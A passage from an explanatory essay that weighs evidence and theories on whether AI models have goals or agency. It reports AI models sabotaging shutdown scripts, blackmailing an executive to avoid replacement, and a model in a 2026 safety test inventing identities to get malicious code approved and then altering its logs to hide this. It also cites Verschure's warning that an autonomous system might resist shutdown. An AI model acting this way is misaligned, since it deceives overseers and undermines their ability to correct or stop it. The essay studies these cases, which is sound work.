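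When energy was plentiful, the creatures shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the attack rate rose above 80% in the strongest models. Masumori and Ikegami also told creatures to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from 100% to as low as 33% when the route led through lethal poison.

The models may have been continuing a familiar story. Human writing is full of people who avoid starvation and poison, and Masumori and Ikegami suspect that the models learned to favour survival from such text. A grid with energy points also looks like a video game, where players usually try to stay alive. Or the models may have been trying to complete their task, since the creature had to survive to deliver the treasure.

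Changing the words would help to separate these explanations. An experimenter could replace "energy" with "counter" and "death" with "removal of the row". If the creatures then stopped avoiding zero, the story would explain much of the original result. If they still avoided it, the experimenter could change the task so that a creature completes it by reaching zero. A model that had avoided zero only to complete its task should then stop avoiding it.

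Experiments have tested whether AI models resist shutdown because they are trying to finish a task. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When it was told to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in only seven. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the sabotage disappeared when they told the model clearly that shutting down took priority over the maths. This suggests that the model was trying to finish its work, not to preserve itself. Palisade later found that other models interfered despite explicit instructions, up to 97% of the time in one set-up, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. But training that rewards finishing tasks could produce the same behaviour in a model that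 places no value on its own survival.

Models may also behave differently when they think a situation isn't real. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails, learned that an executive planned to replace it, and had the chance to blackmail him. It did so in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it said it was being tested. This is evidence that the model wasn't simply playing along with an obvious fiction when it blackmailed him. However, the beliefs a model states may not be what caused its behaviour.

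### Incidents in 2026

According to Fourie, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in a 2026 safety test, an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, researched a piece of software's maintainers, invented several identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, goals that nobody programmed but that help a system reach the one it was given.

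The incident is good evidence of planning. If we attribute to the model the goal of getting the code approved, we can explain the false identities and the cover-up together, which we could not do by describing its individual outputs. The incident is weaker evidence about whose goal this was, because the deception served the task that testers had set and the model had learned from a great deal of writing about hackers.

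Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, draws a sceptical conclusion from other incidents in mid-2026. Rates of harmful behaviour, which had been between 31% and 82%, fell when the scenario contained clear signs that it was real, and malicious uploads stopped. One model's harmful behaviour fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the ordinary safeguards of a commercial product. Verschure infers that the systems were conforming to whatever standards their situation suggested. That fits role-play well, but it doesn't rule out goals, since a person who behaves better when the stakes are real also has goals. The Anthropic result points in the opposite direction, and together the two suggest that no single account of role-play covers every model.

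In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), Boudry argued that language models show only the appearance of deception. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, as when a moth's wings mislead a bird. Boudry says that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copying. He adds that models do nothing unless somebody gives them a task.

This is a good reason not to assume that models are selfish. But a secretary who pretends to callers that her boss is out deceives them even if she gains nothing by it. Deceiving someone requires trying to give them a false belief, whoever benefits. Boudry's argument therefore does not settle whether Mythos 5 was trying to mislead the maintainer, which is the point in dispute.

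### Verschure's six capacities

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure thinks that behaviour can't settle whether a system is an agent, because a system can imitate an agent's behaviour without working like one. He proposes to test for six capacities that together make up what he calls Responsible Autonomy. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* reports his example of a person who finds a lost wallet on the way to work.

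| Capacity | In the wallet example | Verschure's verdict on current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling: thinking beyond the immediate situation | She pictures the owner discovering the loss | Shallow: models use learned representations, but training has fixed these |
| Endogenous drive: acting from needs of one's own | She wants to get to work on time | Absent: people supply the objectives |
| Leeway: generating alternatives | She thinks of finding the owner, going to the police or putting up a notice | Absent: models sample at random from patterns in data that people supplied |
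| Normative self-governance: working out norms and holding back because of them | She doesn't keep the money | Absent: models conform to norms from training but can't revise them |
| Diachronic integrity: keeping commitments over time | She has always valued honesty | Partial at best: a long memory isn't a commitment |
| Experiential ownership: recognising an action as one's own | She knows that the decision was hers | Absent: models don't compare intentions and results with a model of themselves |

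In Verschure (2026), *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, a companion paper, each capacity has a mathematical measure. Diachronic integrity, for example, is

T = (J / J_max) × [(B₀ − B_J) / B₀]₊ × K_J

J is the number of steps the system thinks ahead, and J_max is the maximum. B₀ and B_J measure how widely its attention is spread over different options at the start and at the end, from 0 for a single option to 1 for an even spread. K_J measures how coherent the process stays, and the plus sign means a negative value counts as 0. A system that thinks six steps ahead out of a possible ten, narrows its spread from 0.8 to 0.2 and has a coherence of 0.9 scores 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.41. One that settles on the same option after a single step scores about 0.07.

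The proposed test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy, starts by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. The tester disturbs the mechanism that is supposed to produce a capacity and checks whether that mechanism changes as predicted before the behaviour does. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* explains why this matters, using the example of a system that always follows a rule. A filter might be blocking forbidden outputs, or the system might be weighing the rule against other priorities. The outputs could be identical in both cases, so only intervening in the process would reveal the difference.

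Testers with full access can change the internal mechanism directly, while those without it have to vary the situation, for example by creating a conflict between two aims. If they can't observe the mechanism well enough, the verdict on that capacity is "not identified" rather than a pass or a fail.

Verschure also predicts that a model whose developers supply its norms should match an autonomous agent on simple norm-following tasks, but fail on drive, leeway and ownership. If it fails on none of the six capacities, or on all of them, his theory is wrong.

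Nobody has yet tested any system on all six capacities. Verschure's verdicts on current AI come from analysing how it works and from a limited outside assessment of the 2026 incidents. That assessment found failures on drive, governance and ownership and left the other three capacities undetermined. Verschure considers all six necessary for Responsible Autonomy, so failing three would be enough to rule it out. Those failures wouldn't show that a system lacks agency in the minimal sense, since an animal might also fail to work out social norms.

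The verdict on drive also depends on a disputed assumption. Verschure requires an agent to be moved by its own needs and not by "supplied reward", so a reinforcement learner fails no matter how flexibly it behaves. People who think a learner can make supplied rewards its own will say this assumes the answer. Verschure answers a similar charge of circularity by saying that the capacities come from the history of philosophy and that systems with very different designs could pass. The point about design is fair, but the reply doesn't justify the condition about rewards.

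He is stricter about the source of rewards than about the source of norms. He accepts that an indoctrinated agent could pass, because the test examines how an agent uses its norms, not how it acquired them. He warns that an artificial agent that passed might resist being switched off, since it would treat this as a threat to its viability. He therefore proposes separate safety tests, including one for whether people can stop the system.

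Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, thinks some of these questions don't need testing. On this account, an agent must stop before crossing certain boundaries, whatever it would gain by continuing. Training from human ratings combines every value into a single score, so Sarma concludes that the resulting model can only trade values off against each other and so can never be an agent.

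This confuses the training process with its product. Training may use a single score, but the trained model doesn't have to calculate that score when it answers. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more copies of genes, yet it produced people who refuse to do certain things whatever they are offered. Experiments are needed to find out whether training has produced anything similar in a language model.

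### What would change each side's mind

Behaviour matters most to Dennett's position. Its supporters should become more confident that a model has a goal if the same preference predicts its choices across different wordings, characters and tasks, especially when acting on that preference means giving something up, and less confident if small changes in the prompt reverse it. On this view, the cover-up by Mythos 5 is stronger evidence of a goal than models' answers about hypothetical lives.

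For Butlin, the important evidence concerns training. Researchers could run the energy simulation with the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the model avoided death equally often both times, it probably learned to do so from human text, and on Butlin's account avoiding death wouldn't be a goal. If the behaviour appeared only after training on tasks where staying active brought more reward, his account would support calling it a goal. The suspicion that ordinary text taught the models to favour survival therefore counts against treating survival as their goal, even though the behaviour looks purposeful.

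Lee would require a machine to reproduce physically without human help, so the simulated creatures that spent energy on reproduction don't meet this requirement.

Behaviour alone can't persuade enactivists that a system is an agent, because their criterion is about what keeps the system in existence. Two robots could look for fuel in exactly the same way, but one might use it to rebuild its own decaying parts, while technicians replace the other's parts every night whatever it does. Only the first would meet the enactivists' conditions, and a film of the robots' movements wouldn't show which one that was. For the same reason, no conversation with a language model could overturn Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict. The evidence would have to come from examining how a system makes and repairs its parts.

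Verschure comes close to this view without requiring living tissue. He allows that an AI system could have sensors and needs that exist only in a computer network, provided the deficit it regulates is its own. An enactivist could accept his test and still ask what would happen to the system if it stopped regulating that deficit.
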